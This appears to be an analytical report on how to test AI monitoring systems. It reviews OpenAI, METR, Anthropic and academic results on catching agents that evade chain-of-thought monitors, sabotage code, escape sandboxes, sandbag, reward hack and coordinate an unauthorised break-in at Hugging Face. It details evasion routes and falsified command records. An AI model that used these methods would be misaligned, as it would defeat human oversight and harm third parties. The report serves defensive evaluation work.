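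| Instructions to Astra | Recall, reasoning only | Recall, full context |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the honeypot | 100% | 100% |
| Attack, with a notice that a monitor reads the chain of thought | Substantially lower | 100% |
| Attack and evade the monitor | Lower still | 100% |

Recall fell even though the notice did not ask Astra to hide anything. OpenAI interprets the drop as a propensity to evade monitoring. However, Astra was already following an order to attack, so the result does not show that it would conceal an attack it had started on its own.

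GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released after Astra, did not evade the reasoning-only monitor even when told to. OpenAI thinks this is probably because GPT-6 Sol has less control over its chain of thought. In a separate test, OpenAI asked models to follow a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chains of thought were of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 23.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

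OpenAI says the full-context monitor caught every attack in the test because the actions themselves were incriminating. An agent cannot break into the storage system without issuing commands against it, whatever its reasoning contains. The monitor may still miss some attacks. OpenAI's discussion of the result does not include the number of attacks tested, but if there were 100, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

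GPT-5.6 Sol could supply better test cases for monitors. At the rate in the updated test, 1,000 of its runs would contain about 530 successful attacks that nobody requested. Evaluators could use these to measure recall on spontaneous deviations in permitted offensive work, but OpenAI reports honeypot recall only for attacks it instructed the model to make. OpenAI's safeguards would not have cut the unrequested attacks short, because they were in observation-only mode during the original test.

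The honeypot test covers only scope violations. Suppose the tester's agent writes the requested exploit for Elm but adds a backdoor. All its commands go to a permitted server, so a monitor that looks for forbidden targets will find none. To catch the backdoor, the monitor would have to compare the code with the tester's request, and the test provides little evidence that it could.

### False alarms on authorised exploits

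OpenAI's account of the honeypot test gives no false positive rate, which is the test's most serious gap. A monitor that flagged every exploit would also have perfect recall but would be useless to a vetted tester.

OpenAI already has much of the data it would need to fill this gap. The runs in which Astra worked on its assigned challenge and left the honeypots alone could serve as clean cases after someone checked them for other deviations. They would be hard for a monitor to judge because they consist of authorised attacks on a vulnerable target. But Astra solved so few challenges that 1,000 runs would contain only about 13 working exploits, and a monitor that tolerates failed attempts might still flag successful ones.

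Ordinary ExploitGym runs would provide more examples of authorised exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved up to 30.3% of the full benchmark, or about 263 challenges, and a judge model had to confirm that each exploit used the intended flaw. If a monitor read 263 such runs without raising an alarm, its false positive rate on authorised exploits would probably be below about 1.1%. The rate might be higher in commercial work, where the customer's terms can be less clear than a benchmark's single named target.

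### Two tests built on ordinary coding

In OpenAI's other two tests, the main tasks are ordinary coding, and only the deviations concern security. The agent isn't authorised to attack anything, so a monitor could do well just by looking for dangerous content.

OAI-repo Sabotage v2 imitates work inside OpenAI. The evaluators start with unfinished coding sessions from the company's employees and restore the files. They also build working versions of the company's services for access control, storage and routing requests to models, all in an isolated environment. The agent has to finish the coding task while secretly committing sabotage, such as disabling monitoring, transferring protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or deploying an unapproved version. The rebuilt services record their own state, so a program can check whether the sabotage succeeded.

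The test has a guided version, in which the agent's private instructions describe one way to carry out the sabotage step by step, and an unguided version, in which they state only the objective. The evaluators remove these instructions from the transcript before giving it to the monitors.

Sneaky Sandbox Escape also adds a private side task to coding work. A sandbox is software that restricts which files and processes an agent can reach. The agent must escape the sandbox and disable a test monitoring process outside it, all within an isolated virtual machine. OpenAI used 40 coding tasks and ten deliberately vulnerable sandboxes, again with and without guidance.

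| Test | Reasoning-only monitor | Full-context monitor |
|---|---|---|
| OAI-repo Sabotage v2 | Astra evaded it substantially more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially with guidance and at low reasoning effort. | Evasion was close to zero. |
| Sneaky Sandbox Escape | Astra evaded it mainly at low reasoning effort, even without guidance. | There was no successful evasion. |

In OAI-repo Sabotage v2, Astra had a low evasion rate against the full-context monitor even though it could complete the sabotage, so the rate can't be explained by the agent being bad at sabotage. A run counts as evading a monitor only if the agent completes the sabotage, and Astra did evade the reasoning-only monitor. Suppose it evades the reasoning-only monitor in 40 of 100 runs and the full-context monitor in 1. Astra must then have completed the sabotage in at least 40 runs, so the full-context monitor's recall is at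 least 39 out of 40.

The full-context monitor missed some sabotage. In one guided run, Astra sent a request meant for a monitored model to an unmonitored server, and the monitor did not flag it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol almost never evaded this monitor. The same was true of Astra when it worked as a persistent agent with a simulated time budget of 30 minutes, but that is a short time for a persistent agent, which may work for days.

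Sneaky Sandbox Escape uses only ten sandboxes, so a monitor that catches every escape from them could still miss one that exploits an unfamiliar weakness.

Anthropic used a comparable measure in SHADE-Arena, where a model succeeded overall only if it completed both tasks and avoided detection. It tested 14 models, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.6 as the monitor. The main tasks there were harmless too, so the results cannot show how well a monitor separates authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

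### Evidence in actions and in reasoning

Monitors that saw actions detected sabotage much better than the reasoning-only monitor did. OpenAI expects that an action-only monitor, which sees everything except the chain of thought, could flag many highly destructive actions. It would have more trouble with subtle deviations that could pass for honest mistakes.

The chain of thought was more useful in OpenAI's wider set of monitorability tests, which do not push models to evade monitoring. Monitors that could read the chain of thought, alone or with the actions, did substantially better on average than those that saw only actions. A vetted tester would probably need both kinds of evidence, because a login to Ash appears in the commands, but the reason a flaw is missing from the report may appear only in the reasoning, if at all.

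The wider tests also show a decline that the perfect honeypot score does not reflect. Measured by g-mean², Astra was easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its actions alone, but it was generally harder to monitor from its reasoning and also harder for a full-context monitor. The full-context monitor therefore keeps its advantage, but it has less useful evidence than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it had to write out. OpenAI gave models a software task and privately told them to solve a maths problem and hide the answer in their code. Astra solved the problems, which were too hard for it to solve without written reasoning, but the full-context monitor always detected the maths. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to deviations that need no written reasoning.

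That limit may be weaker in authorised offensive work. The maths had nothing to do with the software task, and the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths. But if Elm and Ash have the same flaw, the reasoning that helps an agent exploit Elm also helps it exploit Ash. The forbidden attack would need little extra reasoning. Most of what the agent wrote would fit the permitted attack, so a monitor could not detect the forbidden one until the agent issued a command naming Ash.

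### Flagging sabotage and paging staff

In OAI-repo Sabotage v2, Astra almost never evaded the full-context test monitor, but it sometimes avoided triggering an urgent P0 page from OpenAI's production system. The results differ because the monitors serve different purposes.

OpenAI designed the test monitor for this particular environment, to find out whether a reasonable monitor could detect the sabotage, and accepted low precision in return for high recall. The production system has to handle all tool-using work with Astra inside the company, recognise many kinds of misbehaviour and decide how urgent each case is. OpenAI ran the paging test on the second layer of the production system it had at the time. It had designed that layer for lower recall than the first.

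A test that measures only recall on planted sabotage does not penalize false alarms. In production, a monitor that read 10,000 clean runs a day and wrongly paged staff about 5% of them would send 500 false pages a day. A stricter standard for paging would reduce that number, but it would leave some real sabotage at a lower priority.

OpenAI describes the paging result as its most cautious measure of evasion because it counts a run as a success for the agent whenever nobody was paged, even if the system raised a less urgent flag. A later review may be enough for some deviations, but if an agent has disabled monitoring, a delay gives it time to act unseen.

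OpenAI expects its priority assignments to become more precise. Readers would also need the rate of false P0 pages on clean work to judge any improvement, because paging a larger share of sabotage would be less impressive if false pages rose just as much.

### Monitoring of customers' agents

OpenAI runs a separate misalignment monitor for external users, based on its internal one. The company's access programmes for vetted users relax some restrictions but do not remove monitoring. OpenAI's threat model for Astra treats action against a live third-party target as harmful unless a trusted user has explicitly authorised it.

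The system card does not give the customer monitor's recall or false positive rate for this distinction. OpenAI says only that it set the thresholds conservatively.

Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Astra in its Chat Completions interface, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. In the newer Responses interface, some requests carry nothing that links them to the same conversation. The monitor can check these requests and send an alert, but it cannot assemble them into a full run or pause the agent automatically. It could miss a deviation that is visible only across several requests, so recall measured on complete transcripts may not apply to these requests.

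When the monitor stops a task, OpenAI's privacy commitments sometimes prevent a detailed explanation. A tester whose authorised exploit triggered the monitor may then struggle to tell whether the agent did something wrong.

### Evidence from AISI and Anthropic

AISI examined abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra succeeded in evading it, and could not complete its planned tests with agents. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI measured the length of maths problems that a model can solve in half of attempts without written reasoning. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

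AISI had also intended to use summaries of the agent's reasoning to monitor its own cyber evaluations. It received Astra's summaries through the interface that OpenAI offers to users, but up to 80% of them were missing from long simulated cyber runs. An outside evaluator with the same access may plan a full-context test but end up with little more than the agent's actions. Evaluators should therefore report how much of the reasoning their monitor received.

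Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in real use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a smaller number of attempts to use a service without permission. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model) contained such attempts, and the model was trying to finish the user's task when it made them. The monitoring found no sandbagging, malicious actions or evasion of oversight.

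These are spontaneous deviations, so they avoid the main weakness of instructed attacks. But the figure includes only what the monitoring caught, and nobody knows how much it missed. It is also a rate per completion, not per run. If a run contained 200 completions and the attempts were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean about 2% of runs contained an attempt.

### Measuring both kinds of error

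OpenAI came closer to measuring both kinds of error when it tested Auto-review for dots, its always-on agents. OpenAI took real runs by its employees' agents and had Astra edit them so that an action was no longer permitted, for example by deleting the part of the user's message that allowed it. This produced 30 runs in each of six categories, including misuse of credentials and ambiguous permission. OpenAI then measured how many of the forbidden actions Auto-review rejected, and how many of 5,000 unedited requests Auto-review denied when they were replayed.

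Auto-review generally did well, though slightly less well when permission was ambiguous. Comparisons between categories are imprecise, because even 27 correct rejections out of 30 would give a 95% interval from 74% to 97%.

The denial rate on unedited requests may overstate the false positive rate, since some of those requests may really have been unauthorised. Human reviewers could correct for this by checking the denials. If Auto-review denied 50 of the 5,000 requests and reviewers agreed with 10 of the denials, at least 40 would be false alarms, or about 0.8% of clean requests.

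Deleting a permission while leaving the action in place is only half of a swap test. Evaluators must also show the monitor the original run and check that it lets the action through. They could run the full test on authorised offensive work by taking successful ExploitGym runs and changing only which target the terms permit.

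## Planted deviations in biology tasks

Suppose a food laboratory asks an agent to plan an experiment comparing how well two baker's yeasts make dough rise. The agent's plan includes a temperature too high for either yeast. The agent has issued no forbidden command, and the wrong number could be a slip, a gap in its knowledge or sabotage. The laboratory may not notice the error until the dough fails to rise. To catch it earlier, a monitor has to know what temperature the yeasts need.

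Some vetted customers do much more sensitive biological work. Through its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, OpenAI gives approved organisations some outputs that it withholds from the public because they could also help someone cause harm. It still monitors this work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, and mentions early cases in which AI directed the design of experiments and people did the laboratory work. In such cases, the agent's transcript may not include the result that would expose a bad plan.

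### Making labels with harmless material

Evaluators can check a sabotaged software patch in seconds by running a test, but checking a sabotaged experiment could take weeks and would be reckless with dangerous material. They therefore need harmless experiments and a way to label experimental plans without carrying them out.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests whether models can find faults in laboratory work. To build it, scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols (step-by-step laboratory procedures) that they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes, and described how the experiment would fail. Other experts reviewed the questions. Evaluators could ask scientists to do the same with harmless protocols, since someone who has often performed a procedure can usually say what a particular change would do. Keeping the protocols unpublished also prevents a monitor from detecting a change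 just because the original was in its training data.

Reviewers should be told which step has changed and then confirm its effect, because experts often miss faults they have to find for themselves. The 80th-percentile score among the 12 experts who took TroubleshootingBench was 36.4%. An expert finding nothing wrong with a plan is therefore weak evidence that it is sound.

A program can label some deviations in data analysis. If an agent leaves out valid measurements, evaluators can repeat the calculation with all of them and see whether the conclusion changes. A program's labels are less reliable when they depend on a prediction about biology. OpenAI is retiring a test in which prediction software scored DNA designed by models. A good score did not show that a design would work in a laboratory.

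Several of OpenAI's newer tests use measurements that outside scientists had made but not published. Evaluators could similarly plant changes in the records of finished experiments whose results they know. A new experiment may still be necessary to test whether a plan works in practice. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio describes a trial with a real laboratory robot, which it ran because its benchmark had measured performance only on a computer.

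### Underperformance on WMDP and coding tasks

The closest evidence from a major developer comes from September 2026, when OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then measured how many of the deliberate errors its monitors caught.

OpenAI does not name the subjects of the 400 questions. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the full set contains 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and its developers filtered out sensitive information. A similar underperformance test in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) used all three subjects. OpenAI may have done the same, so we can't treat OpenAI's result as being about biology alone.

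OpenAI repeated the test with 50 internal coding tasks. It used a specialised monitor that looked for signs of underperformance in the chain of thought, and the first layer of its production monitor, which read the full transcript without the instruction to underperform. Their recall on Astra's runs was as follows:

| Monitor and instructions | WMDP | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised monitor, Astra told to evade it | Below 11% | 0% |
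| Production first layer, Astra not told to evade | Close to zero | Below 50% |
| Production first layer, Astra told to evade | Close to zero | 2.1% |

There were three attempts at each of 50 coding tasks, so a recall of 2.1% means the production layer caught at most three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did not underperform on the coding tasks even when told to, so OpenAI could not measure recall for that model on those tasks.

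On WMDP, the specialised monitor caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors, even when the model was instructed to evade detection, while the production layer caught almost none. Assuming the specialised monitor, like the production layer, did not see the instruction to underperform, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained the evidence and the production layer did not flag it. Astra is a harder case because it can also keep the evidence out of its reasoning.

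OpenAI's full-context monitor caught all of the honeypot attacks, but those attacks broke rules, which a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question does not do. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Flagging every wrong answer would not solve the problem. The models got 15.2% of the WMDP answers wrong under normal conditions and 31.1% wrong when told to underperform, so about half of the errors in the second case would probably have occurred anyway. A monitor that flagged all of those errors would have a precision of about 50%, even though the instruction to underperform applied throughout. In real use, where deliberate errors are presumably rare, almost every flag would be a false alarm.

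Evaluators can make deliberate errors easier to identify by choosing in advance which wrong answer the model should give. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes a test in which the model's instructions named a particular incorrect answer. If a question has four options and honest errors are spread evenly among the three wrong ones, only a third of those errors will match the named answer. A model whose errors nearly always match it is probably following the instruction.

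Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is underperforming on safety-related tasks without being told to. This is a concern rather than a measurement, and AISI found no sabotage when it tested unprompted behaviour during simulated AI safety research. But the concern is hard to rule out because monitoring for underperformance is poor.

### Finding known faults in ProtocolQA

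A monitor needs enough biological knowledge to recognise a bad plan. ProtocolQA, a question set from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests some of that knowledge using published protocols with serious errors planted in them. Test-takers read the result of following a faulty protocol and must work out how to fix the protocol. OpenAI converted 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones. Astra scored 41.4% on this version, compared with an 80th-percentile score of 54% among 19 expert scientists.

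The 41.4% is evidence only about whether Astra has the knowledge a reviewer needs, and does not estimate a monitor's recall. ProtocolQA is easier than monitoring because it reveals that the protocol contains a fault and describes the outcome, but harder because it asks for a repair, when a monitor would only have to notice that something was wrong. Every protocol is faulty, so the test cannot measure false alarms. OpenAI's wider monitorability tests also used a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor.

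Other tests give a more favourable picture of Astra's knowledge. It scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, above the experts' 36.4%. On a set of 322 virology questions, it scored 55.8%, while OpenAI puts the 80th-percentile expert at about 31%. But a high score on such questions may not carry over to a long transcript, where an agent's mistake may be buried among hundreds of ordinary steps. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio evaluator cautions that a virology troubleshooting test of this kind measures only single-turn conversations.

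Refusals also need to be scored differently in a monitor test. When OpenAI assesses how dangerous a model might be, it calculates a second score that counts refusals as correct answers, because the model may be able to answer questions it refuses. This raises Astra's TroubleshootingBench score to 63.5%. The lower score, which doesn't count refusals as correct, is the relevant one for a monitor, because a monitor that refuses to assess a transcript has not caught anything.

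### A prototype monitor for biology agents

No developer appears to have published a test of how well a monitor catches planted deviations by biology agents. The closest available work is a hackathon prototype that Nilsson describes in *Success Is Not Safety*. The prototype uses harmless imitations of biosecurity work. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a made-up table using only the data supplied. The agent writes a correct summary but also retrieves biological background the task did not require.

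Nilsson used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as both agent and monitor. Excluding ambiguous cases left 1,200 runs, of which 720 went beyond the permitted scope and 480 stayed within it. The monitor flagged 659 of the 720 (91.5% recall) and none of the 480.

However, the monitor had help from a program that assigned each run to one of five levels of biological capability, from analysing supplied data to preparing for synthesis. The monitor received information about these levels. In 65 of the violations, the agent stayed within its permitted level but did more than the task required. The monitor caught 39 of these (60%), compared with 95% of the other violations. The 60% rate is probably a better guide to how the monitor would perform on work for a vetted laboratory, where an agent may misuse a capability it has permission to use.

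Nilsson then added a set of rules that checked the finished run against its scope. Recall rose to 719 out of 720, with no false alarms. The rules did not have access to the correct labels, but a program had also produced those labels, using criteria written for the same few scenarios. Close agreement is therefore unsurprising and provides little evidence of how the rules would perform on unfamiliar work.

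A human reviewer checked 50 runs and agreed with the program in 45 of them on whether there was a violation. Nilsson recommends a larger check with several reviewers, including a biosecurity specialist. The prototype also covers only agents that do too much, so it does not test whether a monitor can catch an agent that quietly spoils an experiment.

### A harmless test with yeast and dough

Evaluators could test all three kinds of deviation without any dangerous material. In the food laboratory, the agent's permitted task might be to analyse the measurements from a finished yeast comparison and write a plan for repeating it. The terms would limit the agent to the supplied files and ask for two documents, a report and a plan. Each experiment would have five versions:

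| Version | What the agent does | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output | It adds a third document, a plan for an experiment that nobody requested. | The list of files it produced |
| Scope violation | It opens another team's results. | The file server's log |
| Sabotaged plan | It deliberately sets a temperature too high for either yeast. | The evaluators' record of the plant, confirmed by experts |
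| Honest error | It sets the same temperature after mistaking a Fahrenheit figure for Celsius. | The source of the mistake, confirmed by experts |
| Correct work | It writes a sound report and plan. | A repeat of the calculations and a review by experts |

The honest errors should include mistakes that agents made without any private instruction, so that evaluators don't invent them all. If there are too few of these, scientists can write more based on mistakes they have seen in laboratories. Runs with honest errors count as clean when evaluators measure how well the monitor detects sabotage.

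A sabotaged plan and an honest error can contain the same wrong temperature. If nothing in the agent's reasoning or earlier actions reveals why it chose that temperature, no monitor can tell the two apart. Evaluators should therefore ask the monitor whether the plan is faulty and, separately, whether there is evidence that the agent spoiled it on purpose. A laboratory would want a warning about the temperature in either case, so a monitor that finds faults well but judges intent poorly could still prevent a wasted experiment.

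With 100 different harmless experiments, the test would contain 500 runs. If a monitor caught 80 of the 100 sabotaged plans, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 71% to 87%. File lists and server logs are enough to label the extra outputs and scope violations, which leaves 300 runs for experts, or 600 labels if two experts judge each run. If they disagreed about 10% of the runs, a third expert would have to label those 30. At 15 minutes per label, the expert labeling would take about 160 hours.

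Even if the monitor raised no false alarms on the 200 clean runs, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean runs, and getting two expert labels for each would take 1,500 hours. It would be more practical to check most of these runs with a program and send experts a random sample.

A monitor that does well on tasks about dough might still struggle with sensitive biology. It may have less knowledge of the subject, refuse to process the transcript, or treat every mention of a pathogen as suspicious. A developer with a vetted-access programme could test for this privately by using real approved work and adding harmless planted actions, such as an agent opening a file outside its scope. The transcripts would already contain sensitive content, so the evaluators would not have to create more.

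## Comparing planted deviations with real ones

A monitor that catches 92% of planted deviations will catch a similar share of real ones only if both leave similar evidence in the transcript, so evaluators need to know what real deviations look like. The most detailed record comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation all downloaded software from the same internal server. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server asking others for it. Other agents found and answered such notes, and later also shared ways to reach the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the server, and staff erased the messages when they rebuilt it.

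Cyber evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

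### Motive

Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit turned out not to be exploitable. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved about 22% of the tasks in the evaluation, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents learned to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. This took them less than four hours, according to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

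An agent with a private side task pursues a second objective unrelated to its main task, and METR's SHUSHCAST prototype told monitors to look for that. The Hugging Face agents began with no second objective. They were trying to score well on their task and could describe almost every step as a means to that end. A monitor that looks only for unrelated work might accept those descriptions.

OpenAI attributes much of the misaligned behaviour in coding work to eagerness and permissive readings of instructions, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was trying to finish the user's task when it went around restrictions. Evaluators can reproduce this motive by giving an agent a task it cannot complete. The tester could ask the agent to exploit a flaw on Elm that cannot be exploited, leave Ash accessible, and see what the agent does once it is stuck.

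Motives can also change during a run. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for what they called the "swarm". By then they resembled agents with a side task, although nobody had assigned them one.

### Concealment

The agents tried to hide what they were doing, but mostly from the scorer. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. If METR's finding applies to the record a monitor reads, even a full-context monitor would need separate logs to check the transcript against.

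OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and the agents described the deception openly in their written reasoning. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. A monitor that could read that reasoning would have had far better evidence than the monitors in OpenAI's sabotage tests, where Astra had instructions to evade them.

Concealment may be more common in other incidents. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a third-party summary of a METR report, lists deceptive behaviour in about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents, including 5 in which the agent's actions could fool a user even on closer inspection. If the summary is accurate, covert planted deviations are more realistic than the Hugging Face case suggests. But the incidents researchers choose to analyse are probably more serious than average, so deception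 could be much less common among all deviations.

### Length and number of agents

Most planted deviations are short. METR's side tasks would take a person two hours at most. By contrast, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report and gets 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July.

Long transcripts make real cases hard to label as well as to monitor. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits. METR's account of who did what is still an estimate, whereas evaluators who plant a deviation know exactly where it is.

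Planted deviations also usually involve one agent. In July, a single agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR randomly sampled 30 runs and found that 9 had received work that originated with that agent. A monitor reading one of those runs might see only a small technical job, with no sign of the plan it served.

Requests between agents also complicate the labels. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The message worked like a prompt injection, but it came from another OpenAI agent rather than an outside attacker. The group as a whole deviated without anyone asking it to, so the case belongs with model-initiated deviations. Evaluators should still mark it separately, because a monitor may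 catch it by spotting the message. They could plant a version in the tester's work by having one agent falsely tell another that the head of security has approved Ash.

A large group of deviating agents gives a monitor more chances to flag at least one. If a monitor caught only 1% of deviating runs, and its misses were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of 700 attackers, but only about a 10% chance when just ten agents had begun to deviate. Saying that the monitor would have caught the incident is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that it has high recall, unless the claim also specifies how early the monitor would have caught it.

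Some agents that found the board read about the attack, called it unethical and left without taking part. Runs like these are difficult clean cases for a monitor, because they contain a lot of text about an attack that the agent did not join. A monitor that flagged such a run would be wrong about that agent, although in July the flag would have led staff to the board.

### The case for worst-case plants

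Evaluators often plant covert sabotage because a monitor also has to work on the next model, even though OpenAI has no confirmed real case at its highest severity level. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "the scary combination". Past incidents cannot show how such a model would behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. A successful covert attack could also do more harm than thousands of minor oversteps.

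A monitor that catches agents trying hard to hide may still miss agents that aren't hiding at all. It will easily catch some of their deviations, since a login to Ash is the same command whatever the motive. But an agent that is hiding something may reveal it by planning how to hide, while an agent that has persuaded itself that its permission extends to Ash has no such plan and may instead write a sincere justification that a monitor tuned on saboteurs could accept.

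*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this worry from agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers' monitor, DeAction, checks each action before the agent takes it. It caught 90% of actions in which an agent obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction, 74% of harmful actions caused by the agent's own errors, and 68% of actions that were merely irrelevant to the task. The researchers explain that attackers' instructions leave recognisable cues that the agent's own errors lack.

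The mix of cases in a test can hide a serious weakness in a monitor. Suppose a test contains 90 planted covert actions and 10 cases of ordinary overreach, and the monitor catches 88 of the covert actions and 3 of the overreach cases. Its recall is 91%. If overreach makes up 90% of deviations in real use, and the monitor catches each kind at the same rate as in the test, its recall there will be about 37%. Evaluators should plant both kinds and report the results separately. Weighting the results by how often each kind occurs in real use gives the best forecast of how many deviations a monitor will catch, but a monitor could do well by that measure while missing every serious attack.

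### Recall by source

Running the same monitor on planted and real deviations is a direct way to test whether the plants resemble the real ones. Ning and colleagues did this with a benchmark of 558 runs. For some of the runs, they gave agents tasks from existing attack benchmarks, in which web pages or pop-ups contain hostile instructions, and kept the runs where the attack succeeded. Agents also made their own errors in these runs, but harmful errors were too rare to collect in large numbers.

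The researchers therefore synthesised more unwanted actions. A language model picked one from 13 templates, such as deleting a file, and chose a plausible moment for it in an ordinary run. The researchers carried out the action, inserted it and replayed the whole run so that later screens reflected the change. In one example, a user wants the subtitles extracted from a video. The agent extracts them, then deletes the video as though tidying up. Three people labelled each action.

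With attacker-requested actions excluded, DeAction caught 66.5% of the deviations in the collected runs and 72.5% of those in the synthesised runs. The researchers conclude that their synthesised cases are not artificially easy, but the benchmark contains only 438 deviations that no attacker requested, too few to establish this. Even if half came from each source, the 95% interval for the six-point gap would run from about –3 to 15 points, so the synthesised cases could be no easier than the collected ones or much easier. The interval would be wider still if actions from the same run resemble one another.

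The gap may also come from the type of action rather than the source. All 13 templates describe potentially harmful actions, while the collected runs also contain irrelevant ones. DeAction's recall is about six points higher on harmful actions than on irrelevant ones, which is almost exactly the gap between the sources. If the synthesised set contains a larger share of harmful actions, that could explain the whole gap. Comparing the sources separately for harmful and irrelevant actions would help to test this.

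The collected runs also represent real use imperfectly. They come from environments full of hostile instructions, where the agent had already fallen for an attack. The deviations are mistakes, so they provide no evidence about agents that deviate knowingly, as many did in July.

OpenAI's honeypot test offers a better-matched comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into the honeypots unprompted in 53% of runs in the updated version. Evaluators could instruct the same model to attack the same honeypots during the same challenges, remove the instruction from the transcripts and give both sets of transcripts to one monitor. The attacks would then differ only in whether they were instructed. Evaluators would need about 920 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between 66.5% and 72.5%. Collecting the spontaneous ones would take about 1,740 runs.

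### METR's natural and prompted transcripts

METR's MALT dataset contains both natural and prompted deviations. It has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models doing software and research tasks. Reviewers confirmed a relevant behaviour in 1,676 of the transcripts. METR had prompted the model to misbehave in 1,505 of those, which leaves 171 natural cases.

To find the natural cases, METR searched its existing runs for unusual scores and suspicious words, and used a model to help classify the results. It found 103 runs with reward hacking, in which a model tries to get a good score by bypassing or ignoring the task's rules. In 32, a model gave up early with plenty of resources left. METR found no natural examples of deliberate sandbagging, so it prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag.

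Claude often mentioned its instructions in its reasoning. METR had another model edit these remarks, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The same model edited the reasoning from every run, including natural and clean runs, so that traces of editing would not identify the prompted ones. Spot checks of a hundred runs found no incorrect edits. The editing keeps the rest of the reasoning intact, but it also makes the agent state a wish to do harm that it never expressed, and that an agent sabotaging a task spontaneously might not state so openly.

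METR scored monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen deviant run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught 80% to 90% of the deviations. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped monitors greatly with sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

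These scores don't show that natural deviations are easier to catch than prompted ones, because the two sets also differ in behaviour and model. The natural cases are mostly reward hacking by a variety of models, while the prompted cases are sandbagging by a single model. METR notes that the natural cases lack variety and the prompted ones are often obvious, and concludes that a strong score on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

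The search for natural cases is also biased. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes to be clean but has not reviewed, with an estimated labelling error of 6%. At that rate, almost 500 of them would be mislabelled, nearly three times the number of known natural cases. The search missed any deviations among these runs, so they are probably subtler than the ones METR found. The same problem affects every collection of real incidents. The Hugging Face case, for example, came to light after agents had caused an outage and broken into another company.

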